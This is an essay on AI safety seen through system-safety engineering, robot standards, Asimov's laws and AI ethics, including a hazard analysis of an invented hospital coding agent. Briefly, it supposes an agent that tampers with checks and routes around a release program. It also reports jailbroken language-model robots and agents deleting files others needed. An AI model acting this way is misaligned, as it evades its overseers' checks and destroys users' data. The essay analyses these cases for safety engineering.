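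*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) summarizes her theory, in which a controller needs four things: a goal, including the limits it must enforce; a way to act on the process; a way to observe it; and a process model, which represents how the process works. Many accidents happen because the process model is wrong.

Some gas boilers have a sensor that cuts off the fuel when carbon monoxide builds up. The sensor's process model is the assumption that carbon monoxide from a blocked flue will reach it. If a decorator moves the sensor into the hall, the carbon monoxide may fill a bedroom first. The family is then in danger even though the sensor, valve and boiler all work as designed, so a more reliable sensor would not help.

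A safe system can also have unreliable parts. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but airlines update them with live measurements and train pilots for sudden changes.

Dobbe applies the theory to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a program to classify people by risk and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell into debt and had to sell their homes. Dobbe asks why nobody's process model included what a false accusation does to a family, whereas a conventional review would focus on the program's accuracy. If the designers had considered this harm, he argues, they would have seen the need for limits, such as a proper way to contest the verdict. Better accuracy alone would have reduced the number of victims but left the rest without that protection.

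### A hazard analysis of a coding agent

Leveson's method for finding such gaps in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) teaches how to use it on real projects. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives its four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios in which they could occur.

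In an invented example, a company runs the appointment system for a group of hospitals. A coding agent writes changes to the software, tests them and deploys them to the live system.

The company wants to prevent two losses: patients missing treatment, and strangers reading patients' records. A hazard must be a state that the designers can eliminate or control, so "a patient is very ill" does not qualify. The hazards are that the live system shows wrong appointments or none (H1) and that it gives people access to records they have no right to see (H2).

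In the control structure, managers set release targets and decide how many agents each engineer supervises. The engineer approves or refuses the agent's riskier changes. The agent deploys changes, reverses them and moves data, and a release program can block a deployment. Error logs go back up to the agent, the agent's summaries to the engineer, and weekly figures to the managers. Drawing this structure already reveals that the engineer learns about the agent's work only from the agent, which is a weakness.

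**Unsafe control actions.** *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* credits Leveson with identifying four ways a controller can go wrong. For every control action, the analyst considers how each of the four could occur and then writes a constraint that would prevent it.

| Kind of error | Example | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A needed action is missing | The agent does not reverse a release when bookings start to fail | H1 | A separate monitor reverses any release after which more than 2 percent of bookings fail |
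| An action is unsafe | The agent deploys a change that removes the login check from a records page | H2 | The release program blocks any change after which a test visitor without a login can open a record |
| An action comes too early or too late | The agent deploys a new booking page before the database can support it | H1 | The release program accepts the page only after the database change has passed its checks |
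| An action stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent stops moving appointments to a new database halfway | H1 | The old database stays in use until a count confirms that every appointment has moved |

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst asks why each error might happen and why the safeguards might not catch it. Suppose the engineer must approve every change to the login system. The engineer supervises 12 agents, each of which asks for 5 approvals an hour, and a careful review takes 4 minutes. The engineer therefore gets 60 requests an hour but can properly review only 15, so the other 45 will get a glance. To make the approvals meaningful, the managers must limit each engineer to 3 agents or require approval for fewer changes.

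This constraint applies to the managers, and no test of the model would have revealed the need for it. The model's behavior still matters, because an agent that often tampers with checks would keep looking for a way around the release program. The company therefore also needs a constraint that prevents the agent from editing that program. One weakness of STPA is that it lists scenarios without estimating how likely they are. Another is that it does not alert analysts to scenarios they have overlooked.

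### Dobbe's lessons and the *International AI Safety Report*

Dobbe's 2022 chapter adapts seven lessons from Leveson's book to AI:

1. Reliable components are neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, so designers should look for hazards in the whole system.
2. Chains of events do not explain complex accidents. Investigators should ask which constraints were missing.
3. Low probabilities guarantee nothing. Designers should state the conditions that have to hold.
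4. Operators make errors because of the environment they work in, so the environment has to change.
5. Reliable software can be unsafe, usually because somebody got its requirements wrong.
6. Systems drift towards higher risk, and audits, investigations and incident reports can reveal the drift.
7. Blame discourages people from reporting problems.

Dobbe overstates the case against probabilities. Safeguards also fail, and a company that can afford only one of two safeguards needs to know which fails less often. Dobbe admires aviation for its safety culture, but Rushby notes that American regulators set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure for flight control systems. Dobbe's stronger argument is that training a model to make fewer errors on average does not distinguish intolerable errors from tolerable ones.

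In February 2025, Dobbe used these lessons to criticise the *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts had published the week before. The experts define the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs, and their definition of a system includes models, filters and interfaces but not the people who use them. Dobbe argues that avoiding harmful outputs is reliability rather than safety. Whether a model's output is dangerous depends on what people and other machines do with it, so safety "can only be designed into/across systems, never solely into AI models".

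He also objects to calling the harm from known faults "unintended". Ordinary users may not expect a malfunction, but developers who know of the fault can foresee the harm and should be responsible for preventing it.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because people can judge safety only for a particular use and a general-purpose model is meant for any use. He also invokes what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can do, but programmers can keep adding features until nobody understands what the software should do, or even what it should not do. Large language models are an extreme case. For many safety-critical jobs, Dobbe would build something simpler, as Rushby suggested in 1988.

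The argument about use is weaker than the word "oxymoron" implies. A climbing rope is not safe on its own, since a climber can tie it badly, but manufacturers still test ropes and state what load they will bear. Climbers need that information to plan a safe ascent. Similarly, a developer might establish that a model almost never deletes files without permission. That alone would not make any product safe, but it would be valuable to everyone who builds a product with the model. The curse of flexibility is a more serious objection, because nobody yet knows how to give a language model a rating as dependable as a rope's.

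Dobbe acknowledges that the 2025 report defines system safety to cover organisations and human factors. The definition appears at the start of the part on managing risks but not in the executive summary. Later publications have moved slightly in his direction. The 2026 edition recommends combining several methods, including threat modelling, tests of dangerous capabilities and incident reporting, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Incident reporting is a standard tool of system safety. The 2026 edition also covers two problems, described in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, that tests of a model alone would miss: people trust AI outputs without enough scrutiny, and companies have economic reasons not to be transparent. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins notes the report's finding that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025,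 with uncertain effects in practice.

The report's main strategy, however, is defence-in-depth, which means layering safeguards so that one catches what another misses. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring. It explains that several are needed because sophisticated attackers given 10 attempts still get past a model's safeguards about half the time.

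System safety engineers would ask whether the layers can fail together. If three safeguards each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions, and they fail independently, only 1 in 1,000 dangerous actions gets past all three. But if the company switches off all three whenever it is behind schedule, and it is behind schedule 5 percent of the time, the share that gets through rises to about 5.1 percent, some 50 times higher. Adding a fourth safeguard would hardly change this figure if the company switched that one off too.

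Researchers who set priorities for the field have also begun to include system safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "system safety assessment" as one of five topics under risk assessment, but covers it in a page or less, compared with about three pages for evaluating AI systems.

### Lessons from disasters

Some researchers are trying to bring the methods of system safety into AI development. In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani and six colleagues examined whether safety engineering frameworks apply to responsible machine learning. In 2024, Rismani, Dobbe and a third researcher published a hazard analysis designed for AI systems. Dobbe recommends it for deciding what limits a particular use of AI requires.

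Two of the six colleagues, Joshua Kroll and Andrew Smart, have since turned from methods to organisations. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on car makers who blamed crashes on drivers. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common measure of how well a model tells two kinds of case apart. The paper argues that a high AUC can hide danger, and that the causes of famous disasters are widespread in the technology industry.

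They name six such causes: poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant rush, suppression of bad news, the belief that safe components make a safe system, and shifting responsibility onto operators. Silicon Valley Bank illustrates the suppression of bad news. Its risk department found that rising interest rates would endanger the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. An American program for allocating health care illustrates poor perception of risk. Its designers worried about bias, but they used past spending as a measure of medical need. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, the program underestimated how ill Black patients were.

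Kroll and colleagues advise companies to give "curmudgeons" the job of looking for the worst case, but experiments show that a devil's advocate has little effect when everyone knows that the dissent is only a role. Critics need access to information, protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, but managers launched anyway. Kroll and colleagues conclude that an organisation must agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive, so that nobody has to argue for them again just before a launch.

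Kroll and colleagues mostly start from disasters and look back for causes, but many companies rush and discourage bad news without ever having a catastrophe. To find out how much each habit adds to the risk, researchers would have to compare organisations that had accidents with similar ones that did not.

Kroll and colleagues also reject questions about risk from hypothetical future AI as a distraction from real systems. This is hard to reconcile with their own analysis, which lists "limited imagination around what could go wrong" among the reasons that organisations underestimate risk. Hazard analysis is also most useful before anyone has built the system. Safety engineers may reasonably doubt particular stories about superintelligence, but their discipline gives them no reason to ignore a hazard because it has not happened yet.

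### A model with no fixed use

John Fox raised the main difficulty for this view in his 2014 interview. He thought that standard safety engineering would probably be enough for domestic robots, which can do only a few things. But people will expect a general AI to deal with situations its designers could not anticipate, and he saw no convincing reason to believe that existing techniques could guarantee its safety. Safety engineers seem to have nothing to analyse if nobody knows what a model will be used for.

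The usual reply is that models cause harm only when somebody uses them, and that each use can be analyzed separately. The hospital company in the example needed to know only what its model could do to appointments and records. For the same reason, evidence from one setting should not simply carry over to another. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military tanker. The subsystem differed in important ways on the new aircraft, Boeing did not tell the pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

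This reply works less well for a chatbot that anyone can use for anything. STPA can still get started because it begins with losses rather than uses. A developer cannot list everything people will ask, but it can list outcomes it must prevent, such as helping someone make a weapon. It can then analyse its own control actions: releasing, restricting, monitoring and withdrawing a model. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download gives up most of these controls, and an analysis would show that before release.

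The difficulty returns when the analyst has to list what an agent can do. If an agent has 5 permitted actions and each can go wrong in four ways, the analyst has 20 questions to answer. An agent with 200 tools requires 800, and if the danger comes from using two different tools in sequence, there are 39,800 ordered pairs to consider. An agent that writes and runs its own programs has no finite list of actions. The company can shorten the list by removing permissions, but this makes the agent less general.

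Responsibility is also divided between the model's developer, who does not know the hospital, and the hospital's supplier, who does not know the model. Dobbe, following Leveson, traces the most serious software problems to this kind of distance between the people who write a program and the people who understand where it will run. A supplier can keep its own analysis manageable by giving the agent few permissions and enforcing the limits outside the agent. It is harder to say whether those limits would hold against an agent actively trying to get round them.

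## How robotics defines a safe machine

Engineers who build industrial robots consider a robot safe if it does not injure the people near it. They can achieve this without knowing why the robot is moving, because a device that stops a moving arm works equally well whether the arm is following its program or malfunctioning. ISO, the international standards organisation, published the first part of its present robot standard in 2006, five years before Yampolskiy's talk. Since the 1990s, a few computer scientists have tried to build safety into a machine's choices, which is harder. Robots run by large AI models need both kinds of protection, but the main industrial standard provides only the first.

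### Distance, speed and force

According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the Unimate was an arm that General Motors put to work in a die-casting factory in the 1960s. It repeated stored commands and could handle parts of up to 500 pounds. Such a machine hurts people by hitting or crushing them, not through bad judgement, since it has none. A fence prevents these injuries as long as people stay outside it.

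The first part of the standard, ISO 10218, is for manufacturers of robot arms, and the second is for integrators, the firms that fit an arm with a gripper, install it in a factory and decide where people may walk. In 2016 ISO added a specification, ISO/TS 15066, for robots that share their space with workers, and a 2025 revision of the standard absorbed much of it. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) finds that the revision roughly tripled the chapter on robot design, added cybersecurity and dropped the term "collaborative robot". The revision refers instead to collaborative applications, because an arm that is harmless with a sponge may be dangerous with a blade. Specialists in system safety likewise argue that the safety of an AI model depends on how it is used.

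The revision also divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has an arm of at most 10 kilograms, pushes with at most 50 newtons and moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second. All other robots are in Class II, and their safety functions must reach "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours, compared with a limit of one per 100,000 hours for Class I. Robot engineers thus accept a low failure rate, but Yampolskiy thought this standard inadequate for machines that redesign themselves.

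When people and robots work without a fence between them, integrators have several options. The robot can stand still while a person is in its space, or a worker can guide the arm by hand. Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the person and the robot stops before they can touch. Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch people but must move gently enough not to injure them.

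Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, calculated both limits for an arm that moves at up to 1 metre a second. The arm needs 0.10 seconds to react to a stop signal and 0.43 seconds to brake. The specification assumes that a person walks towards it at 1.6 metres a second. The minimum distance is the sum of how far the person walks in that time, how far the arm travels before it reacts, and how far it travels while braking at an average of half its speed:

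1.6 × (0.10 + 0.43) + 1 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.43 ≈ 0.85 + 0.10 + 0.22 = 1.17 metres.

The full formula also includes allowances for sensor errors and for how far someone can reach in before the sensors detect them, but these were close to zero here. Svarny and colleagues acknowledge that the specification is stricter about braking. If the arm is treated as moving at full speed until it stops, the distance rises to 1.38 metres. In their own, lower figure, the person's walking accounts for nearly three quarters of the distance, so better brakes help mainly by giving the person less time to approach.

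If the robot keeps moving when someone is closer than that, its speed must not exceed

*v* = *pA* / √(*μk*),

where *p* is the greatest pressure the body part can bear in a brief collision, *A* is the area of contact, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and *μ* combines the masses of person and robot. For a blow to the chest over 1 square centimetre, *pA* is 240 newtons, *μ* is 9.2 kilograms and *k* is 25,000 newtons per metre, which gives 0.50 metres a second. Svarny and colleagues slowed the arm to 0.42 when a person came near and stopped it only if the person's head came too close, because the specification allows no contact with the head by a moving robot. In a mock pick-and-place task, this was faster than any of the other collaborative arrangements they tried.

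Their safeguard depended on software that finds people in camera images, and the camera had no safety certification. AI can therefore be part of the protective system as well as the danger. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that the functional safety standards require engineers to allow for the software's longest possible running time and for hardware faults. Each extra tenth of a second of calculation adds 16 centimetres to the required distance between the robot and the person, just to allow for the person's walking.

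### Asimov's laws and their critics

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov imagined robots that needed no fence because safety was part of their brains. His three laws, which he devised in 1940 and published in 1942, are in order of priority:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or stand by while one comes to harm.
2. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law.
3. It must protect itself, unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

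*Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) treated the stories as a thought experiment about whether such rules could control real machines. The article and its second part, published in January 1994, describe four main weaknesses.

The wording of the laws is ambiguous. A robot that has to pull a bar "firmly" bends it, because it interprets the word differently from a person. The laws also require judgement, since almost any action carries some risk. For example, one robot knocks the breath out of a girl to save her from a tractor. The laws can also produce deadlock. One robot circles a source of danger at the distance where its order to approach exactly balances its need to protect itself. Somebody also has to check that every robot has the laws and that nobody has altered them.

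One of Clarke's examples resembles the accidents that system safety engineers study. A person tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve the milk. The drinker dies, though neither robot knowingly harmed anyone.

Clarke tried to repair the laws by adding others that the stories assume. One says that a robot may not help design or make another robot unless the new one is also subject to the laws. This is close to the grand challenge that Yampolskiy set 17 years later, to keep safety intact as machines design their successors. But each addition made the set harder to apply, and Clarke concluded that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. The stories are weak evidence for such a general claim, because Asimov's plots depended on the laws failing. They better support the narrower claim that short rules in everyday language leave most of safe behavior undefined.

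In 2009 two American engineers objected that Asimov's laws put responsibility in the wrong place. A robot is legally a product, so after an accident people look for whoever built it, instructed it or failed to stop it. The engineers proposed a first law for humans instead: nobody may deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. They also wanted control to pass smoothly between robot and operator, and complained that many robots did not stop or return home when they lost their radio signal. Their argument about responsibility does not depend on what robots can understand, but some of their other objections are dated. For example, they thought robots could not follow the laws because machines understood language too poorly, which is no longer the main obstacle.

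### A program that avoids doing harm

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, took the first law seriously as a technical problem. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, subtitled "a call to arms", asked four questions:

1. How can designers define harm formally?
2. How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an impractical amount of computation?
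3. What should it do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm?
4. When should it stop people from harming themselves?

Their main example is a "softbot", a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 percent. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. Amodei and colleagues later called this kind of damage a negative side effect.

To define harm, Weld and Etzioni introduced two kinds of constraint. Under the stronger, "dont-disturb", the agent must never make a given condition false. For the softbot, the condition might be that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. Formally, if the condition holds for a file when the agent receives its order, it must hold for that file after every step of the plan. The agent does not have to repair violations that already existed.

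Suppose the softbot considers deleting a file called paper.tex. Its planning program compares the effects of the deletion with the constraint and finds a violation unless the file is on tape. It then has four possible responses:

- **Disavow:** The violation already existed, so the action makes nothing worse. This does not apply, because the file exists.
- **Confront:** The harmful effect occurs only in some circumstances, and the agent makes sure they do not arise. This fails too, because deletion always removes the file.
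- **Evade:** The agent satisfies the constraint in another way, here by copying the file to tape first.
- **Refuse:** The agent drops the action and looks for another way to free up space.

The weaker constraint, "restore", only requires the agent to clean up afterward, for example by recompressing any files it had to uncompress. Weld and Etzioni answer their third question with a strict ranking in which "dont-disturb" overrides the user's order and the order overrides "restore". The softbot will therefore disobey an order rather than destroy valuable files, but it will leave a file uncompressed if the order requires it.

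This design avoids the deadlock in Asimov's story because an agent can satisfy any number of "dont-disturb" constraints at once by doing nothing. But it leaves out half of the first law, so the agent may stand by while someone comes to harm. Weld and Etzioni considered extending the constraints to other people's actions, but expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying. It might also spend all its time looking for dangers instead of working.

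The check is quick. The time it takes grows with the number of effects of an action multiplied by the length of the constraint, although avoiding harm can make the search for a complete plan longer. The difficulty is that the method assumes the agent knows everything relevant about its world, nothing else changes that world, and every action has a predictable result. In the recent Gray Swan test, an agent freed up storage by deleting another team's file. A "dont-disturb" constraint on files in use would have helped only if the agent knew that the other team was using the file. Weld and Etzioni called weakening these assumptions the most important open problem.

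### Checking an agent that keeps learning

A safe plan may become unsafe if an agent changes it as it learns. Diana Gordon, a researcher at the US Naval Research Laboratory who also published as Diana Gordon-Spears, worked on this problem from the late 1990s. Her paper *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers* (1998) introduced the idea of learning methods that are guaranteed to preserve a safety property. She developed the idea in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), which answers Weld and Etzioni's call as it applies to agents that learn.

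Gordon represents an agent's plan as a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. Before deployment, a program called a model checker searches all the plan's reachable states for a violation of a stated property, such as "never delete a user's file". If it finds one, it returns an example, and the designers repair the plan. After deployment, the agent adapts its plan to unexpected conditions, and the checker examines the plan again after every change.

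Checking every combination of the agents' states can take too long. In Gordon's example, one rover on another planet collects samples and a second carries them to a lander, which transmits data to Earth. Each rover has two states and the lander has three, so there are at most 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations to check. Twenty agents with three states each would have about 3.5 billion, and a rover may not be able to wait while a computer checks them all.

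Gordon identified changes that cannot break certain properties, so those properties need no new check. For example, a change that only removes possible sequences of actions cannot create a forbidden one, though it might leave the rover stuck. For other changes, she wrote programs that recheck only the affected part of the plan. In her tests, one was up to half a billion times faster than rechecking everything.

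This is the earlier work that Yampolskiy credited in 2011. It fits his grand challenge well, since the agent changes repeatedly and has to pass a check each time. But Gordon's agents change only their plans. The checker, the list of properties and the way the plan represents the world stay fixed, whereas a machine that redesigns itself could change any of them. In 2012, Yampolskiy and Fox listed constraining an AI's behaviour among the misguided approaches, a criticism that seems to apply to Gordon's work too.

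Today's learning systems are also much harder to check than Gordon's plans, because a large neural network is not a short list of states. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), published 28 years after Gordon's first paper, is still a research plan. It proposes agents that build models of the world that a program can verify while the agents learn. When the safety margin becomes too small, the verifier would make the agent gather more data or correct its model.

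### Who drew the border, and why

Several groups, each for its own purposes, distinguished robot safety from AI safety in roughly the same way, though nobody formally divided the two.

In 1994, Weld and Etzioni noted that robotics by then dealt mainly with motion, forces, path planning and low-level control, so "The First Law of Agenthood" might be a better title for their paper. They kept "Robotics" in the title as a tribute to Asimov. Under this division by subject, roboticists make sure that an arm moves as intended, while AI researchers decide what a machine should do.

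Safety engineers defined a safe machine by what they could certify. In the autumn of 2000, members of a mailing list on safety-critical systems, including Leveson, debated what to do about intelligent components. Harper's *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* repeats the advice several of them gave. Engineers should first try to design the AI out of the system. If the customer insists on it, they should isolate it behind components that contain no AI. If that is impossible, they should withdraw from the project. Harper explains that formal methods can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specified behaviour is safe in the real world.

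Yampolskiy judged an AI's danger by its ability. He accepted AI that works in a limited domain, such as sorting mail, and was alarmed only by general intelligence. His founding paper cites articles on the ethics of robots but no robot safety standard. Omitting the standards is reasonable if the danger comes from a machine that can outwit its guards, since a fence designed for a welding arm would not hold it.

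The standards have the narrowest scope of all. ISO (2025) limits the second part of ISO 10218 to industrial robots and to hazards that the integrator can reasonably foresee, in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. It excludes medical, military and household robots, as well as service robots that the public can approach. Some of these have their own standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots. The narrow scope makes exact limits possible, because an integrator who knows the arm, the tool and the task can calculate a safe distance to the centimetre.

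### Robots run by large AI models

The border worked while robots had fixed tasks. A robot run by a large AI model takes an instruction in ordinary language, interprets camera images and decides what to do. A bad decision can injure someone even if the arm moves exactly as intended.

Somebody in a workshop might tell a robot arm on a wheeled base to clear the bench. If the arm moves a bottle of solvent to a free shelf above a heater, the workshop could be on fire an hour later, even though the arm never exceeded its speed limit or came within 1.17 metres of anyone. The calculations of distance and force would not have revealed the mistake, because they concern contact between robot and person.

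The model's choice of tool can also make a speed based on the contact limits unsafe. The permitted speed of 0.50 metres a second assumed that the arm would press on at least 1 square centimetre of the chest. If the model picks up a screwdriver with a tip of 1 square millimetre, the area is a hundred times smaller, and the same formula allows only 5 millimetres a second. An integrator who knows that the robot will use a screwdriver can plan for this, but when the model chooses the tool, the safe speed depends on a choice that has not yet been made.

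Much of the 2025 standard still applies to such a robot. Its protective stops, speed limits and separation distances apply whatever software controls the arm, and its new cybersecurity rules require protection against people who try to take over the robot. But the standard does not cover the hazards of movement when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, or the hazards of handling dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal. Hartmann and colleagues report that the list of tasks an integrator must consider grew from 10 to 22 and now includes changes to the application. A robot that accepts any instruction may change its application several times an hour, and no integrator can carry out a new risk assessment each time.

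Early experiments suggest that the worry about bad choices is realistic. In 2024 Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used specially worded requests to get three systems run by language models, including a commercial robot dog, to accept harmful physical tasks, often with a 100% success rate. In 2025 Andrew Hundt and colleagues reported that language models approved dangerous or unlawful instructions for a robot, including one to take away a person's mobility aid. Both groups used models that are now several generations old, and Hundt and colleagues studied the models' answers, not moving machines. Both also began with harmful requests, whereas the workshop fire could result from a harmless request fulfilled in a bad way, as with the softbot.

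Engineers can combine the two traditions. The model proposes a plan in named steps, such as "pick up the bottle" and "put it on the shelf", and a separate program checks each step against constraints like Weld and Etzioni's before the arm moves. Nobody has to verify the model itself, only a short plan, and the stops and speed limits still apply if the check fails. The checker can prevent the fire only if someone has written a constraint about flammable liquids and heat, and if the camera recognises both the solvent and the heater. Some newer models produce movements directly, with no list of steps for a program to check. For robots that use these models, engineers have to rely mainly on limits to speed, force and reach, and on keeping solvents out of the room.

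## The AI ethics objection to how the field chose its problems

For researchers in AI ethics, the central problem is whom AI harms now, whose decision led to the harm, and what redress the victims have. They begin with cases such as an arrest made because software matched someone's face to a stranger's. The person arrested may never learn that software played a part, whereas a worker injured by a robot arm can usually find out who installed it and claim compensation. Many AI ethics researchers think that AI safety researchers chose other problems for bad reasons.

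In 2011 Yampolskiy rejected machine ethics, which differs from AI ethics in that it concerns the machine's own moral judgements. A police chief who buys a face recognition program makes a moral judgement, but the program does not.

In the AI ethics view, a system can do harm while working exactly as its makers intended. For example, the technology industry depends on poorly paid workers, many of them in poorer countries, and making a model more accurate would not raise their wages. TIME describes work on this dependence by DAIR, the research institute of the computer scientist Timnit Gebru.

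### *Gender Shades*

The study that did most to establish this approach concerned programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three such programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing test sets consisted mostly of light-skinned faces. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist settled the skin type of each. The programs made these errors, in percent:

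| Company | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The figure for everyone depends on who is in the test set. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the portraits, darker men 25.0, lighter women 23.3 and lighter men 30.3, so Microsoft's average was

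0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 ≈ 6.3 percent.

In a test set the US government published in 2015, the same four groups made up 4.4, 16.0, 20.2 and 59.4 percent. With that mix and the same error rates, Microsoft's average error would have been about 2.2 percent. A buyer who saw only that average would not have guessed that the program misclassified one in five darker-skinned women.

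The gap also appeared in the South African portraits, which had the most consistent lighting and poses, so poor photographs do not explain it. Every face that Microsoft's program got wrong in that set belonged to a darker-skinned woman. But guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, and the study did not follow anyone harmed by an error. Buolamwini and Gebru also did not address consent and redress, though they considered both part of accountability.

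### What has changed since 2018

The programs improved quickly, probably in part because of the publicity. By August 2018, all three companies had released new versions, and the gap between the groups with the best and worst results had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon's program, which *Gender Shades* had not tested, still misclassified 31 percent of darker-skinned women that month.

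Face recognition, which police use to identify suspects, has improved less evenly. The most accurate programs in American government tests now show very small differences between groups, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026), but most programs are still more likely to misidentify women, the elderly and people with darker skin.

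British police search more than 19 million custody photographs with the 2020 version of a facial recognition program. Its maker has updated the program several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The National Physical Laboratory tested the 2020 version for the Home Office. At a lower accuracy setting, the rate of false matches was 0.04 percent for white people, 4 percent for Asian people, 5.5 percent for Black people and 9.9 percent for Black women, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. In 10,000 searches for people whose photographs are not in the database, those rates would produce about 4 false matches if the people are white and 990 if they are Black women.

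Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police had known about the bias for over a year, and that forces successfully argued against a measure that reduced it because it gave them fewer suspects. Nobody had told the data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, which called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The official *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* expresses confidence that training and manual checks protect the public. But according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the police inspectorate has since found that some officers treated the program's scores as entirely accurate and that forces were not recording how they used it.

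The American Civil Liberties Union knows of 14 people in the United States whom police wrongfully arrested after relying on face recognition. One of them, Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, spent six months in jail in 2021 over bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited, and was still asking for an apology nearly five years later. Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026) reports that someone on a mailing list for investigators had run the suspect's picture through a program and sent back her name.

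Detroit is the more hopeful case. Three people sued after the city's police arrested them on false facial recognition matches, and a 2024 settlement forced the department to tighten its rules. The department ran 100 facial recognition searches in 2023 and 9 in 2025.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out present harm?

Talk of human extinction can look like an evasion to people who work on such cases. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged everyone to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes this demand in order to answer it. The complaint is based on the premise that attention to extinction takes concern, money or legislation away from present harm, and researchers can check whether it does.

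The premise looks false for public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant read five headlines about AI on one topic, either catastrophic risk, present harms or benefits, except for a control group that read none. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which every group thought were more likely than catastrophes.

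In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The third, larger experiment found no such drop.

Five headlines are limited exposure, though, and the critics worry mainly about institutions. A person can fear two things at once, but money a ministry spends on one problem is not available for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulation.

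Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, answer that politicians have kept legislating on present harm. California's governor signed several bills on matters such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples suggest that concern about extinction does not stop such measures, but nobody knows how many more there would have been without that concern. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are likely. For example, someone worried about extinction may see little point in removing biased material from training data.

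It is still unclear whether concern about extinction has reduced funding for work on present harms. To find out, researchers would have to compare what governments and foundations spent on that work before and after they took up extinction risk, and compare this with spending by similar bodies that never took it up.

### Who gains from the framing

Critics also argue that talk of extinction benefits the companies that build AI. A company that describes its product as a possible threat to humanity is also advertising the product's power. Its executives become the experts whom governments consult, and rules for future systems cost it less than rules for its current products. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) noted that the major companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research even as they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing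 products.

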